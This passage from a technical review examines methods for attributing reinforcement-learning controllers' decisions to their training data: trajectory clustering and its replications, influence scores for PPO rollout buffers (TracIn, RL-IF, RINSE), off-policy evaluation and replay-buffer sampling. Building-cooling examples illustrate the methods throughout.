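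| Mild working days | 300 | 9 °C | 1.00 |
| Weekends | 208 | 7 °C | 0.55 |
| Working days after a chiller repair | 42 | 9 °C | 0.10 |

Removing either the mild working days or the days after the repair raises the setpoint by three degrees. The method attributes the decision to the days after the repair because removing them changes the dataset less. This is useful because an engineer can check what happened to the sensors during the repair.

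The rule always selects a cluster, even when no removal changes the action. In that case all the distances are zero, every cluster ties, and the tie-break picks the one whose removal disturbs the data least. An investigator therefore has to check first that some removal changed the action. When actions are continuous, exact ties are rare. A cluster whose removal moves the setpoint by 3.01 degrees is then selected over one whose removal moves it by 3.00, however much data each contains, unless the investigator counts near-ties as ties.

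The attribution is also coarse, because one episode can be responsible for a cluster's effect even if the other 41 episodes in the cluster contributed nothing to it. Deshmukh and colleagues show individual episodes, usually three from the selected cluster, but they choose them by how well they match the situation being explained. Nobody has retrained without those three episodes, so only the cluster as a whole has passed a removal test.

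### Grid worlds and video games

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, none of which involved infrastructure. The simplest is a grid world, where a program moves between cells to reach a goal and avoid lava. The reward is +1 for the goal, −1 for lava and −0.1 for every other move. They collected 60 episodes from other learners and grouped the episodes into 10 clusters. Each retrained policy differed from the original in only 2% to 14% of states, and the method attributed decisions to only three clusters.

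One cluster received half of the attributions, but removing it lowered the estimated value of the starting state only from 0.3061 to 0.3046. Removing another, which received 37.5%, lowered the value to 0.2857. A cluster can determine the choice in a particular cell without affecting the return much, so its share of attributions is a poor measure of how much performance depends on it.

The grid world also shows why searching a log for similar situations isn't enough to explain a decision. In one cell the policy moved right, and two of the three episodes offered as an explanation ran through distant parts of the grid. A learner can use information about the goal or the lava from one episode when it plans a route from somewhere else. Likewise, a building controller might choose a setpoint at dawn because of data from hot afternoons.

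Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2024) repeated the experiments in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study with nearly the same title as the original. They ran the grid world with five random seeds. Removing the cluster they number 6 lowered the starting value from 0.307 to 0.287, while most other removals barely changed it. Cluster 6 received a share of 0.500 ± 0.237 of the attributions. Unlike in the original study, the most frequently selected cluster was therefore also important for performance, but its share varied widely between seeds.

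The results for Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, are harder to defend. Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recorded games into 30-step pieces, which formed eight clusters. The table lists their figures in order of distance from the full dataset. The starting value is an estimate of the long-term return, not a score from playing the game.

| Cluster removed | Estimated starting value | States where the action changed | Distance from full dataset | Share of attributions |
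|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

Every removal changed the action in about nine states out of ten, including the two removals that did not lower the estimated value. Retraining may have caused much of this change, regardless of which data were removed. Training again on the full dataset with a different seed would show how much, but the published comparison has no such control. Changes this widespread can't do much to distinguish one cluster from another, and the shares of attributions do follow the distance column closely. Cluster 3, whose removal reduced the estimated value almost to zero, received the smallest share.

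Deshmukh and colleagues then trained the Seaquest policies with a second algorithm, found similar shares, and took this as a sign that the method is reliable. But the distances depend only on the data and the encoder, so they had to be the same for both algorithms, and they bias the attribution toward the same clusters. The published figures for changed actions are also identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so the agreement adds little support for the method's reliability.

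The paper claims that the policy trained on all the data matches or beats the retrained ones. Its own results contradict this for clusters 5 and 7 in Seaquest and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where removing any one of three of the ten clusters raised the estimated value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the claim did not hold for HalfCheetah or for Q\*Bert, an Atari game absent from the original paper. Their Seaquest values also differed from the original ones.

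The method can work even if this claim is false. Removing bad data ought to improve a controller, and investigators are often looking for such data. But removing a cluster must have a larger effect than retraining alone, and the Seaquest results give little reason to believe that it did.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable result in a second replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, concluding that the method was effective. They reused the original code for the grid world, wrote their own for Seaquest and HalfCheetah, and tried another way of clustering.

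Both replications also looked at whether people find the explanations convincing. In the original study, ten people who knew the grid world chose the method's episode as the best explanation 70% of the time. When they could choose several, one of the two attributed episodes did no better than a random one. With 20 participants, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed episodes. Feng and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting the explanations in complex environments. These results don't settle whether the attributions are right, because people's agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible. A method that always matched people's guesses would also be of little use to an investigator.

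### Splitting an episode by behavior

A day in a building includes a morning start-up, an afternoon peak and a night on standby, and averaging them into one embedding can hide the part relevant to a decision. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments instead. Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut their longer recordings into pieces of 25 or 30 steps, but at fixed intervals. The newer method tries to cut where the behavior changes.

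The method trains a network to predict future states from a sequence of states and actions, representing each moment with one entry from a codebook of 16 or 128 entries. It then builds a graph of the entries, links them according to how often one follows another and how far apart they are, and divides the graph into groups. Each group counts as one behavior, and a segment lasts as long as the data stay in the same group. The published formula for the links seems to contain an error, because it adds the squared distance between two entries, which makes dissimilar entries look more closely related, contrary to the stated aim.

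The attribution step differs more from the original. Rishav and colleagues train one imitation model on the segments of each behavior, then find the model whose action is closest to the controller's in the state of interest. They don't remove data or retrain the controller, so the method needs much less computation per decision. However, it only measures how similar the actions are. Suppose a cooling controller lowers its setpoint at noon, and the imitation model with the closest action was trained on afternoon peaks. The controller might have done the same without training on those afternoons, if its start-up records had been enough to learn from.

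The encoder also reads only states and actions, so the segmentation can't distinguish a segment with a corrupted reward from a clean one with the same states and actions. This is a serious gap for an investigator who suspects the reward signal. The older method does include rewards in its embeddings.

Rishav and colleagues tested the approach on HalfCheetah, Seaquest and a grid world with lava and two goals, using data from partly trained policies. They found ten behaviors each in HalfCheetah and Seaquest, and twelve in the grid world. Some have clear meanings, such as "filling oxygen" in Seaquest or "crossing lava" in the grid world, but three of the Seaquest behaviors are varieties of exploration. The researchers tuned one setting to get groups that people could interpret, and they acknowledge that some groups are still hard to identify by eye and that noisy environments blur the boundaries.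 They say attribution was highly accurate but support this with example sequences, without an accuracy figure or a comparison with retraining. They provide fair evidence that the segments are recognizable but none that the segments caused the decisions.

Dividing episodes into segments can also be combined with removing data. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study controllers that balance several objectives, such as speed and energy use. They run a finished controller for 25 episodes, cut the episodes into overlapping 20-step segments, and cluster the segments. They train one substitute policy on all the segments and others with one cluster missing, then compare how well each policy does on each objective. If every objective gets worse, they suspect that the remaining data were poor. If one improves while another gets worse, the missing behavior probably helped to set the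 balance between them.

An operator could use the same comparison to see how a controller trades comfort against energy. But the segments come from running the controller after training, so the method doesn't remove data from the original training log, such as a faulty sensor reading, and can't show where the controller learned a behavior.

### Records that change an estimate of a policy's worth

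Before installing an offline controller, an operator can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how well it would perform from records that a different policy produced. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) measure how much such an estimate depends on each record. Their score is again a leave-one-out difference, the estimate without the record minus the estimate with it. They flag a record if removing it would change the estimate by more than a chosen fraction, 5% in their experiments.

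This can be done for each record because nothing has to be retrained. One version of the paper's estimator predicts the value of an action in a state by averaging over similar records, so the effect of removing one can be calculated directly. If five similar records average −100 and one of them is −60 because of a faulty meter, the other four average −110, and removing the faulty record lowers the local estimate by 10. This also changes the estimates for every earlier state from which the policy could reach this one, and the paper gives an exact formula for the total effect. A record has the most influence when few others resemble it, the policy would take the same action, and the rewards that follow are unusual.

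The first test of the method used a simulator of chemotherapy. With plenty of data, the estimate was within 1% of the true value and the method flagged no records. With less data, the error was 38%, and the method flagged a sequence that ended at a point where no similar record showed the policy's next action. In such cases the data can't support an evaluation, and an expert doesn't need to review the flagged records to establish this.

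The real-data test used 6,863 records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and the method flagged six of them. One flagged record accounted for 29% of the estimate. It showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient, which an intensive-care doctor judged to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. After the team replaced the reading with the patient's previous normal value, the method no longer flagged the record. Another flagged record showed treatment arriving one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. Correcting the time stamp also removed the flag.

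The team had built the policy from 346 other patients, so neither faulty record could have affected what it recommended. Correcting the records changed only the estimate of how good those recommendations were. An episode's influence on such an estimate also depends on the estimator. When the team applied three standard estimators to the same simulated data, the most influential episodes were different for each.

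The method is therefore a good check on a cooling controller before installation. A stuck energy meter that reads zero overnight could make a wasteful policy look efficient, and the method could find the responsible records among years of data. It can't explain why a controller that is already running lowers the setpoint at dawn, because the calculation takes the policy as given.

### A cooling controller trained from building logs

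None of these studies attributed a building controller's decisions to training episodes. Six years of logs, the span of the collection that Goldfeder and colleagues assembled, contain about 2,190 days for one building. Removing one day at a time would take 2,190 training runs, while removing one of ten clusters at a time would take only ten. The logs meet the clustering method's requirement of a fixed dataset, but it is much less certain that the clusters would be meaningful.

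Deshmukh and colleagues used ready-made encoders for the video game and the running robot. An analyst with building logs would probably have to train one, and its embeddings would tend to reflect whatever varies most in the data, which in a building is likely to be weather and occupancy. The clusters might then mostly correspond to seasons. If the cluster of hot days is removed, the retrained controller has to extrapolate in August, and a change in its action shows only that it needed hot-day records. A sensor fault that affected ten days scattered through the year would be spread over several clusters, so removing any one cluster would leave some of the faulty days in the data.

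The retraining step works with any grouping, so an analyst can instead group episodes by the building's history, using maintenance records, software versions and known sensor faults. An engineer would recognize these groups. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups episodes by the policy that seems to have produced them, because offline datasets often mix the behavior of several policies. This would suit a log that spans a change in the control rules or a period when operators often intervened. It would help less with a log from one unchanging set of rules, where the recorded actions may hardly vary, as Luo and colleagues found at their chiller plants.

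Two clusters can also contain the same information. If the mild working days and the days after the repair are each enough to produce the 6 °C setpoint, removing only one of them leaves the setpoint unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out a related limit, that the method assigns each decision to exactly one cluster. An analyst could remove clusters in pairs, but ten clusters make 45 pairs, each needing another training run.

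The comparison is also informative only if retraining gives stable results. If the controller sometimes picks 9 °C after training on the complete log with a different seed, the three-degree change in the invented example is no evidence that the repair was responsible. The analyst should therefore train several times on the full log before removing anything. If the change is larger than the variation between those runs, the analyst can narrow down the cause by restoring half of the 42 days, retraining, and repeating with whichever half affects the decision. This takes about six rounds if one day is responsible, and can fail if several are.

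None of this applies directly to a controller that gathers its own data, a case Deshmukh and colleagues left to future work. A PPO learner that has discarded its rollout buffers has no dataset to cluster. Even with a complete log, deleting a cluster shows only the effect of removing those episodes while the rest of the log stays fixed, including later episodes that the changed learner might never have produced.

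BCOOLER's team retrained the chiller-plant controller daily, so the log was fixed only for any one day's networks. An analyst could remove a group of past days from that log, retrain, and see which commands change. The result would apply only to that day's controller, given the log it had.

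## Scoring the records in a recent rollout buffer

A PPO learner trains in rounds, each on a fixed rollout buffer that it then discards. While it trains on a buffer, no new records arrive, so the records in that buffer move its parameters from one checkpoint to the next. Hu and colleagues measure how much each record contributed to that change. They leave out how the change affected the data collected in later rounds, which makes the question narrow enough to answer without retraining.

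### From a parameter update to a score

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give the rate at which the quantity changes as each parameter increases. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the PPO objective for record $i$ alone. With $b$ records in a training batch and a learning rate of $\eta$, the simplest kind of update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_i g_i$$

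so $g_i$ is the direction in which record $i$ pushes the parameters. For a small step, an attribution target $f$ changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the step:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_i \nabla f(\theta)\cdot g_i$$

The sum has one term per record. A record counts in favor of the target if it pushes the parameters in a direction that raises the target, and against it if it pushes the other way. PPO uses each record several times in a round, ten in Hu and colleagues' benchmark runs, so they add up the terms from every update that used it:

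$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, i \in \text{batch } j} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot g_i(\theta_j)$$

The method leaves out the constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking. It adapts TracIn, which other researchers developed for supervised learning.

Papers in this area use different sign conventions. Here, a positive score means that the record raised the target. Hiraoka and colleagues' leave-one-out difference has the opposite sign because it subtracts performance with the record from performance without it. Liu and colleagues subtract in the same order but use the negative of the return, so a helpful record has a positive score in their results too.

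As an invented example, take a cooling controller with only one state and two actions, pre-cooling and waiting, each with probability 0.5. It stores a separate number for each action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the action more likely. The log of the probability of pre-cooling has the gradient (0.5, −0.5), because it rises with the pre-cooling logit and falls with the waiting logit. Suppose the buffer holds a record of pre-cooling with an advantage estimate of +2. At the start of a round, the gradient of the PPO objective for this record is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, or (1, −1). If the target is the log-probability of pre-cooling, the score is

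$$1 \times 0.5 + (-1)\times(-0.5) = 1$$

If the learner made one update on this record alone with a learning rate of 0.1, the formula would predict a rise of 0.1 in the log-probability. The exact rise is 0.095, which takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.55.

A record of waiting with an advantage of −2 also has the gradient (1, −1) and scores 1, because discouraging waiting has the same effect as encouraging pre-cooling. If the pre-cooling record's advantage had been mistakenly estimated as −2, its score would be −1.

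All states share the same weights in a neural network, so a record collected in one state can affect others, which could not happen if every state had its own logits. The simplest example is a controller whose preference for pre-cooling is a weighted sum of two features, heat and occupancy. The table gives the scores of three pre-cooling records, each with an advantage of +2, when the target is pre-cooling on a hot working day. All probabilities are again 0.5.

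| Record collected on | Heat, occupancy | Score for pre-cooling on a hot working day (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A hot working day | 1, 1 | 1 |
| A hot weekend | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| A cold weekend | −1, 0 | −0.5 |

The hot weekend counts because learning from it raises the weight on heat, and the working day was also hot. Pre-cooling went better than expected on the cold weekend too, but learning from that weekend lowers the weight on heat, which makes pre-cooling less likely on hot days. In a real network, the features are what the earlier layers have learned to compute, so they are much harder to interpret, and they change during training.

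Clipping also stops further updates in a round from adding to a record's score once the probability ratio of its action has passed the clip limit in the direction its advantage favors.

### Scoring against an action or against the return

Hu and colleagues use two targets. One is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular state, as in the example. The other is a substitute for the expected return, since calculating the return itself would require new episodes from every slightly changed policy, and returns vary a lot from episode to episode. The substitute is

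$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{A}_i\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The sum rises when the policy makes actions with positive advantage estimates more likely. It runs over the $n$ records already in the buffer, collected by the policy at the start of the round, so the learner doesn't have to gather more.

At the start of the round, the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ equals the average of the records' own gradients $g_i$. A record's return score therefore compares its gradient with the average for its buffer, and records with negative scores have gradients that oppose that average. If an energy meter fails for three records out of 2,048, those three may well stand out, but if the meter was wrong throughout, the faulty records are consistent with each other and can score well. The return target measures progress towards the reward the learner received, even if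 an operator would not want that reward.

Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. One of their tasks was FrozenLake, a small grid in which the program has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The worst records included moves away from the goal with positive advantages and moves towards it with negative ones. To check the advantages, the team estimated each one again by averaging the returns that followed the same state and action. Many of the harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, often by a large margin. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the example, since a wrong sign turns a score of 1 into −1.

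They measured this only in FrozenLake. For MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, they show individual records that fit the pattern, such as one with a positive advantage even though the program drifts away from the goal. They also tried discarding records with large advantage errors without computing influence scores. This worked about as well as influence scores in FrozenLake, but worse than no filtering in MiniGrid. One possible reason they give is that the program rarely visited the same state twice, which made the second estimate noisy. A building's temperatures almost never repeat exactly, so an engineer would have the same problem and would need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state.

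### How a simulated car learned to slow down

Researchers can use the action target to trace a single behavior as it forms. In Highway, a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues chose to study the action "slower" when the car is close behind another vehicle. They looked at the highest-scoring records in each round as the probability of that action rose.

In the early rounds, the top records were those in which the car slowed down and the advantage was positive, or did something else and the advantage was negative, almost regardless of the traffic situation. Later, the top records came mainly from situations that resembled the target, in which the car was also tailing another vehicle. Near the end of training, almost all scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise.

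The team measured the change with a quantity called roughness:

$$R = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is a record's score divided by the largest score in the round, the weight $w_{ij}$ is high if the fully trained network represents records $i$ and $j$ similarly, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. It was high at first, dropped sharply as the clusters formed, and then stayed low with small fluctuations. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which a program swings up a two-part pendulum.

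Suppose a PPO traffic controller has learned to hold a side street on red for too long. Scoring the last buffer before deployment would probably produce noise, because by then the behavior is settled and no record changes it much. An investigator should score buffers from the rounds in which the probability of holding the red light was rising, and finding those rounds requires checkpoints saved during training. Even then, the top records from an early round may come from quite different traffic situations, because the network has not yet learned to tell them apart. Such records can contribute to the behavior without appearing to explain it.

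### Filtering the buffer

To test the return scores, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from one buffer and retrained on the rest from the checkpoint at the start of that round. The resulting policy was usually better than one trained on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of records at random usually gave a worse policy than the full buffer did.

One exception was round nine in Highway, where the learner's performance dipped and removing that round's negative records made it worse. If the records in a buffer push the learner in a bad direction on average, the records that oppose that push may be the good ones. Hu and colleagues say the scores are reliable as long as PPO's overall trend is upward. But an investigator is more likely to care about a round where training went wrong, and the return scores are least trustworthy there.

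The team then made filtering part of training. Before each round of updates, their algorithm scores the records in the buffer and discards some of those with negative scores. It uses only the parameters from the start of the round, which takes less computation than following every update. Scoring took no more than a quarter of a second per round, while the updates took between 1.4 and 4.5 seconds. Across six simulated benchmarks, the filtered learners needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO. Random filtering did much worse than standard training, so the gain did not come from using less data.

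The best share of negative records to discard ranged from half in FrozenLake to about 6% in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot. The team found it by trying a range of shares on each task, so someone who had to guess in advance should expect to save fewer training rounds. In LunarLander, where a program lands a small spacecraft, discarding an eighth of the negative records saved 28% of the rounds on average, while discarding all of them saved 9%. The team's explanation is that the effect of discarding many records isn't the sum of their individual influences. Each score describes one record's effect while all the others are present, so it no longer applies once the learner has discarded hundreds of them.

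Similar filtering works in language models. With it, Hu and colleagues needed about a quarter of the usual time to train a model to produce less toxic text. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reports better results than standard PPO on reasoning tasks, with a smaller buffer.

These results are good evidence that the return scores can identify records worth discarding, but weaker evidence about what caused a particular behavior. Hu and colleagues removed records according to their return scores, and did not remove the top records for "slower" to see whether the car stopped slowing down. They acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A record's score does not estimate how the controller would have turned out without that record, mainly because the record also affects which data the controller collects later, and partly because TracIn was never quite that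 kind of estimate. The derivation also assumes the simple update shown above, but many learners use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. A record can also rank highly just because its gradient is large. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, found that ranking a language model's training steps by gradient size alone did about as well as using targeted scores.

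### Following a record through later updates

A score confined to one round can also be wrong about a record's eventual effect. Liu and colleagues removed individual LunarLander records and measured the effect over increasingly long stretches of training. Two records of actions that steadied the spacecraft appeared harmful over a short horizon but were helpful over a longer one. These examples were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often this happens, but the team also found that single-round scores generally overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

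Their method, RL-IF, follows a record's effect through the updates that come after it. Let $d$ be the change in the parameters that the record causes. Just after the update that used the record, $d$ is $\frac{\eta}{b}g_i$, the same push as before. At update $j$ of a later round, it becomes

$$d_j = A_j\,d_{j-1} + B_j\,d_0$$

with

$$A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b}H_j, \qquad B_j = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x g_x\,q_x^{\top}$$

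Here $I$ is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the records $x$ in the batch, and $q_x$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action in record $x$.

The term with $A$ is the optimization effect. Two learners with slightly different parameters respond differently to the same batch. The matrix $H_j$ of second derivatives of the training loss, summed over the batch, determines whether their different responses widen or narrow the difference between their parameters.

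The term with $B$ is the sampling effect. It uses $d_0$, the difference at the start of the round, because the policy collected the buffer then. If the difference makes the action in record $x$ more likely, records like $x$ become more common, and their push $g_x$ gets more weight. This term is zero in the record's own round, because the learner has already collected the buffer.

With a single parameter, the matrices are numbers. Suppose a record shifts the parameter by 0.01, and the next round has two updates with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.02$. After the first update the shift is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0092. After the second it is 0.9 × 0.0092 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.0085. Without the sampling effect it would be 0.0081. The final score is the remaining shift multiplied by the gradient of the target at the end of the window. With many parameters, the updates can also change the shift's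 direction, so a record that lowered the target at first can end up raising it.

Liu and colleagues score every record in the window with one backward pass, because carrying a separate shift forward for each record would take far too long. They start from the gradient of the target at the end and carry it backward through the updates, taking its dot product with each record's gradient. This requires the parameters and the batch from every update. The derivation also requires a smooth objective, so the team replaced PPO's clipping, which isn't smooth, with a penalty on large policy changes. The theory fits a controller trained with the usual clipped objective less well.

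### Comparing the scores with actual removal

Removing one record usually changes a controller less than ordinary random variation does, so Liu and colleagues mostly tested their scores on groups of records. For each of two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, they drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 training samples from two consecutive rounds of PPO. The predicted effect of removing a subset is the sum of its scores. They measured the actual effect by removing the subset, retraining 32 times with newly collected data, and averaging the results. Their measure of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, where 1 means the predictions rank the subsets perfectly and 0 means they are no help.

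They also removed single records in FrozenLake, again over two rounds and with new data, and here they report an ordinary correlation.

| Task | Random scores | Simple gradient score | RL-IF, optimization effect only | RL-IF, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, subsets | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah, subsets | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake, single records | – | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

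For the two robots, following the later updates clearly helped. The simple score for Ant was indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.10. But 0.19 and 0.22 are still low, perhaps partly because noise in the retraining results limits how well any score can do. Scores of this quality aren't reliable enough for an investigator to identify one record out of thousands as responsible.

The agreement was much closer when the later data stayed the same. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of removing the records over one to five rounds of frozen data, and found a high correlation that declined slowly as the number of rounds grew. The simple gradient score did well over one round but poorly over more. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, also kept the buffers fixed and reported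 a strong correlation with retraining. Both tests check only the optimization effect, because there is no sampling effect when the data is frozen.

### When new data change the answer

For Ant and HalfCheetah, including the sampling effect made almost no difference to the scores' accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect alone is often enough. This is consistent with Rege's proof that a frozen log can reverse the sign of a record's influence, because that reversal needs very large steps. The robots trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the test covered two rounds, which is closer to the small-step case where Rege found the gap negligible.

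FrozenLake had a learning rate 50 times higher and a loss with much less curvature. The sampling effect raised the correlation there from 0.46 to 0.69, also within two rounds. The team calculated a rough indicator of the sampling effect's importance from the learning rate, the curvature and the sensitivity of the policy's choices to its parameters. The indicator was about 18,000 times higher for FrozenLake than for Ant. Three tasks are too few to establish the value at which the effect starts to matter for a controller.

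For longer runs, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the two versions of their calculation. Over $H$ later rounds, the relative difference is at most

$$e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha} - 1$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the initial learning rate and with how strongly the data depend on the policy. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the limit after 100 rounds is about 6%. But the proof requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to the number of rounds since the record. If it stays constant and each round adds a relative difference of 1%, the more general version of the bound allows $1.01^{100} - 1$, or 170%. The team's own benchmark settings list a single learning rate for each task.

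The bound compares the sampling effect with the largest optimization effect that a shift in any direction could have. If a record's own optimization effect on the target is close to zero, the sampling effect can therefore change whether the record helped or harmed, even when the bound is small.

There is another reason to doubt that the sampling effect is small. In practice, the $B$ term accounts for how a changed policy chooses actions in the states it visits, but not for how those actions lead it to different states. This may be harmless over two rounds of a running robot. But when a chiller can't restart for two hours, or a traffic jam outlasts several signal cycles, an action affects later states for much longer. If the estimate misses most of the sampling effect, adding it would barely change the scores even where the true effect was large. The low correlations for Ant and HalfCheetah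 can't rule this out.

Ignoring the sampling effect over a few rounds is therefore reasonable for a controller trained with small steps. For a long run, or for a plant in which actions have lasting consequences, collecting the rollouts again from a checkpoint is the better check.

### Cleaning several rounds at once

Liu and colleagues used the scores in a filtering method called RINSE. The learner trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if its average return falls. RINSE then scores the records from those rounds against the last policy and discards a set share of the most harmful ones. It returns to the checkpoint from the start of those rounds and retrains on the remaining stored records. The next group of rounds starts from the resulting policy.

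The second pass reuses the same log instead of collecting new data, so a score that includes only the optimization effect suits this procedure. RINSE's success therefore further supports the frozen-log scores, but not the claim that the sampling effect is generally small.

On six simulated tasks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. It also used less data than Hu and colleagues' single-round filter on all six. The largest gain was on Ant, where the best average return was 1,643 with RINSE, compared with 862 with the single-round filter and 734 with standard PPO. The RINSE figure has a standard error of 409 over three runs, so its exact value is uncertain.

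Using less data doesn't always save time, because scoring and retraining added between 62% and 128% to the time each round took. RINSE reached standard PPO's performance sooner on four tasks, taking 64% of the time for HalfCheetah, but took slightly longer for Ant and 16% longer for FrozenLake. The extra computation may not be worthwhile with a simulator that produces five-minute steps almost instantly, but in a real building each of those steps takes five minutes, so saving data matters far more than saving computing time.

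For Ant and HalfCheetah, the team tried windows of one to ten rounds. Extending the window helped up to about five rounds, and the longest windows were sometimes slightly worse. The team had expected long windows to cause problems because the stored records come from policies that differ more and more from the one being retrained.

Ten rounds is a small part of a training run, and Ant trained for 500. These experiments therefore don't measure how a record from round 20 affects behavior in round 400. Nautiyal's language-model test included this kind of delay. The rollouts that had taught the behavior were all early, and a baseline that searched only a late window found none of them. If an analyst suspects that a sensor fault in the first week of training caused a controller's present behavior, the last few buffers are the wrong place to look, even if the scores are accurate.

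## Which stored experiences shape a controller with a replay buffer

A stored record influenced the final controller only if the controller would have been different without it. The replay buffer's contents alone can't establish this. At the end of training, an off-policy learner's buffer may still hold records of a sensor fault from the first week, but the learner may never have drawn them for an update, or may have drawn them hundreds of times and learned nothing from them that it didn't also learn from other records. A large prediction error doesn't establish influence either, since it may come only from a noisy reward.

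### How often the learner draws a record

Suppose a buffer holds 1,000,000 records. At every step the learner adds one record and draws a batch of 256 uniformly at random. Once the buffer is full, each new record overwrites the oldest, so a record stays for 1,000,000 steps. Each batch contains a given record 0.000256 times on average, so the learner draws that record about 256 times before overwriting it.

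Suppose a fault on a power grid produced 50 records, a little over four hours of data at five-minute steps. A fault record turns up in only about one batch in 78, but the learner draws these records about 12,800 times in total while they are in the buffer. Whether that is enough to teach the controller about faults depends partly on how the other 255 records in those batches, and all the batches in between, change the network.

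The size of the buffer doesn't affect the number of draws. With $b$ records in a batch, a capacity of $C$ and $\rho$ updates per new record (the replay ratio), the expected number is

$$\frac{b}{C} \times \rho C = b\rho$$

A larger buffer only spreads a record's draws over a longer period. A record added near the end of training misses most of its draws. In this example, a record added 1,000 steps before the end has a 77% chance of never being in a batch.

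The learner draws early records more times because they initially share the buffer with few others. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that in a growing buffer, the learner is expected to draw record $t$ about $b\rho\ln(N/t)$ times by the time the buffer holds $N$ records. The table applies this formula to the example and adds the draws made after the buffer fills and before the learner overwrites the record.

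| Position of the record | Draws while the buffer fills | Draws afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 1,768 | 0 | 1,768 |
| 10,000th | 1,179 | 3 | 1,182 |
| 100,000th | 589 | 26 | 615 |
| 500,000th | 177 | 128 | 305 |
| 1,000,000th and later | 0 | 256 | 256 |

Learners often collect some records before the first update, which lowers the highest draw counts. If the learner waits for 5,000 records, it draws each of them about 1,360 times, which is still five times as often as it draws a late record.

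A controller that learns in a real building and adds a record every five minutes would take nine and a half years to fill this buffer. It would probably never overwrite a record, and its earliest records would keep their advantage throughout training. A fast simulator can fill the same buffer early in training.

A false reward can also affect more updates than these counts include. Some learners use n-step returns, which add up the rewards of $n$ consecutive records before using a value estimate. With $n = 3$, a false reward enters the updates that start from three different records, or about 768 draws instead of 256. Even with $n = 1$, the false reward changes the estimated value of its own state, which the learner uses in the targets for records that lead to that state.

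### What prioritized replay changes

Some learners draw a record more often if they predict it badly. The prediction error $\delta$ is the quantity in brackets in the Q-learning update, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the current estimate. Prioritized replay, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes it, usually draws record $i$ with probability

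$$P(i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_i = (|\delta_i| + \epsilon)^{\nu}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every record some chance of being sampled, and $\nu$ sets how strongly sampling favors records with large errors. Sampling is uniform when $\nu$ is 0. If $\nu$ is 1 and the grid-fault records have errors 20 times the typical size, about one batch in four now contains a fault record.

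Drawing records unevenly biases the value estimates, so implementations multiply each record's update by a weight proportional to $(N P(i))^{-\kappa}$, where $N$ is the number of records in the buffer. With full correction ($\kappa = 1$), the learner draws the fault records 20 times as often but scales each of their updates down by a factor of 20, so the average update is the same as with uniform sampling. An analyst who counts draws without the weights would greatly overestimate the effect of the fault.

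A large prediction error can also persist because the record is wrong. Suppose a stuck energy meter shows no energy use for one hour of cooling. Training on accurate records from similar hours keeps moving the estimate back toward the correct value, so the error on the faulty record stays large and the learner keeps sampling it.

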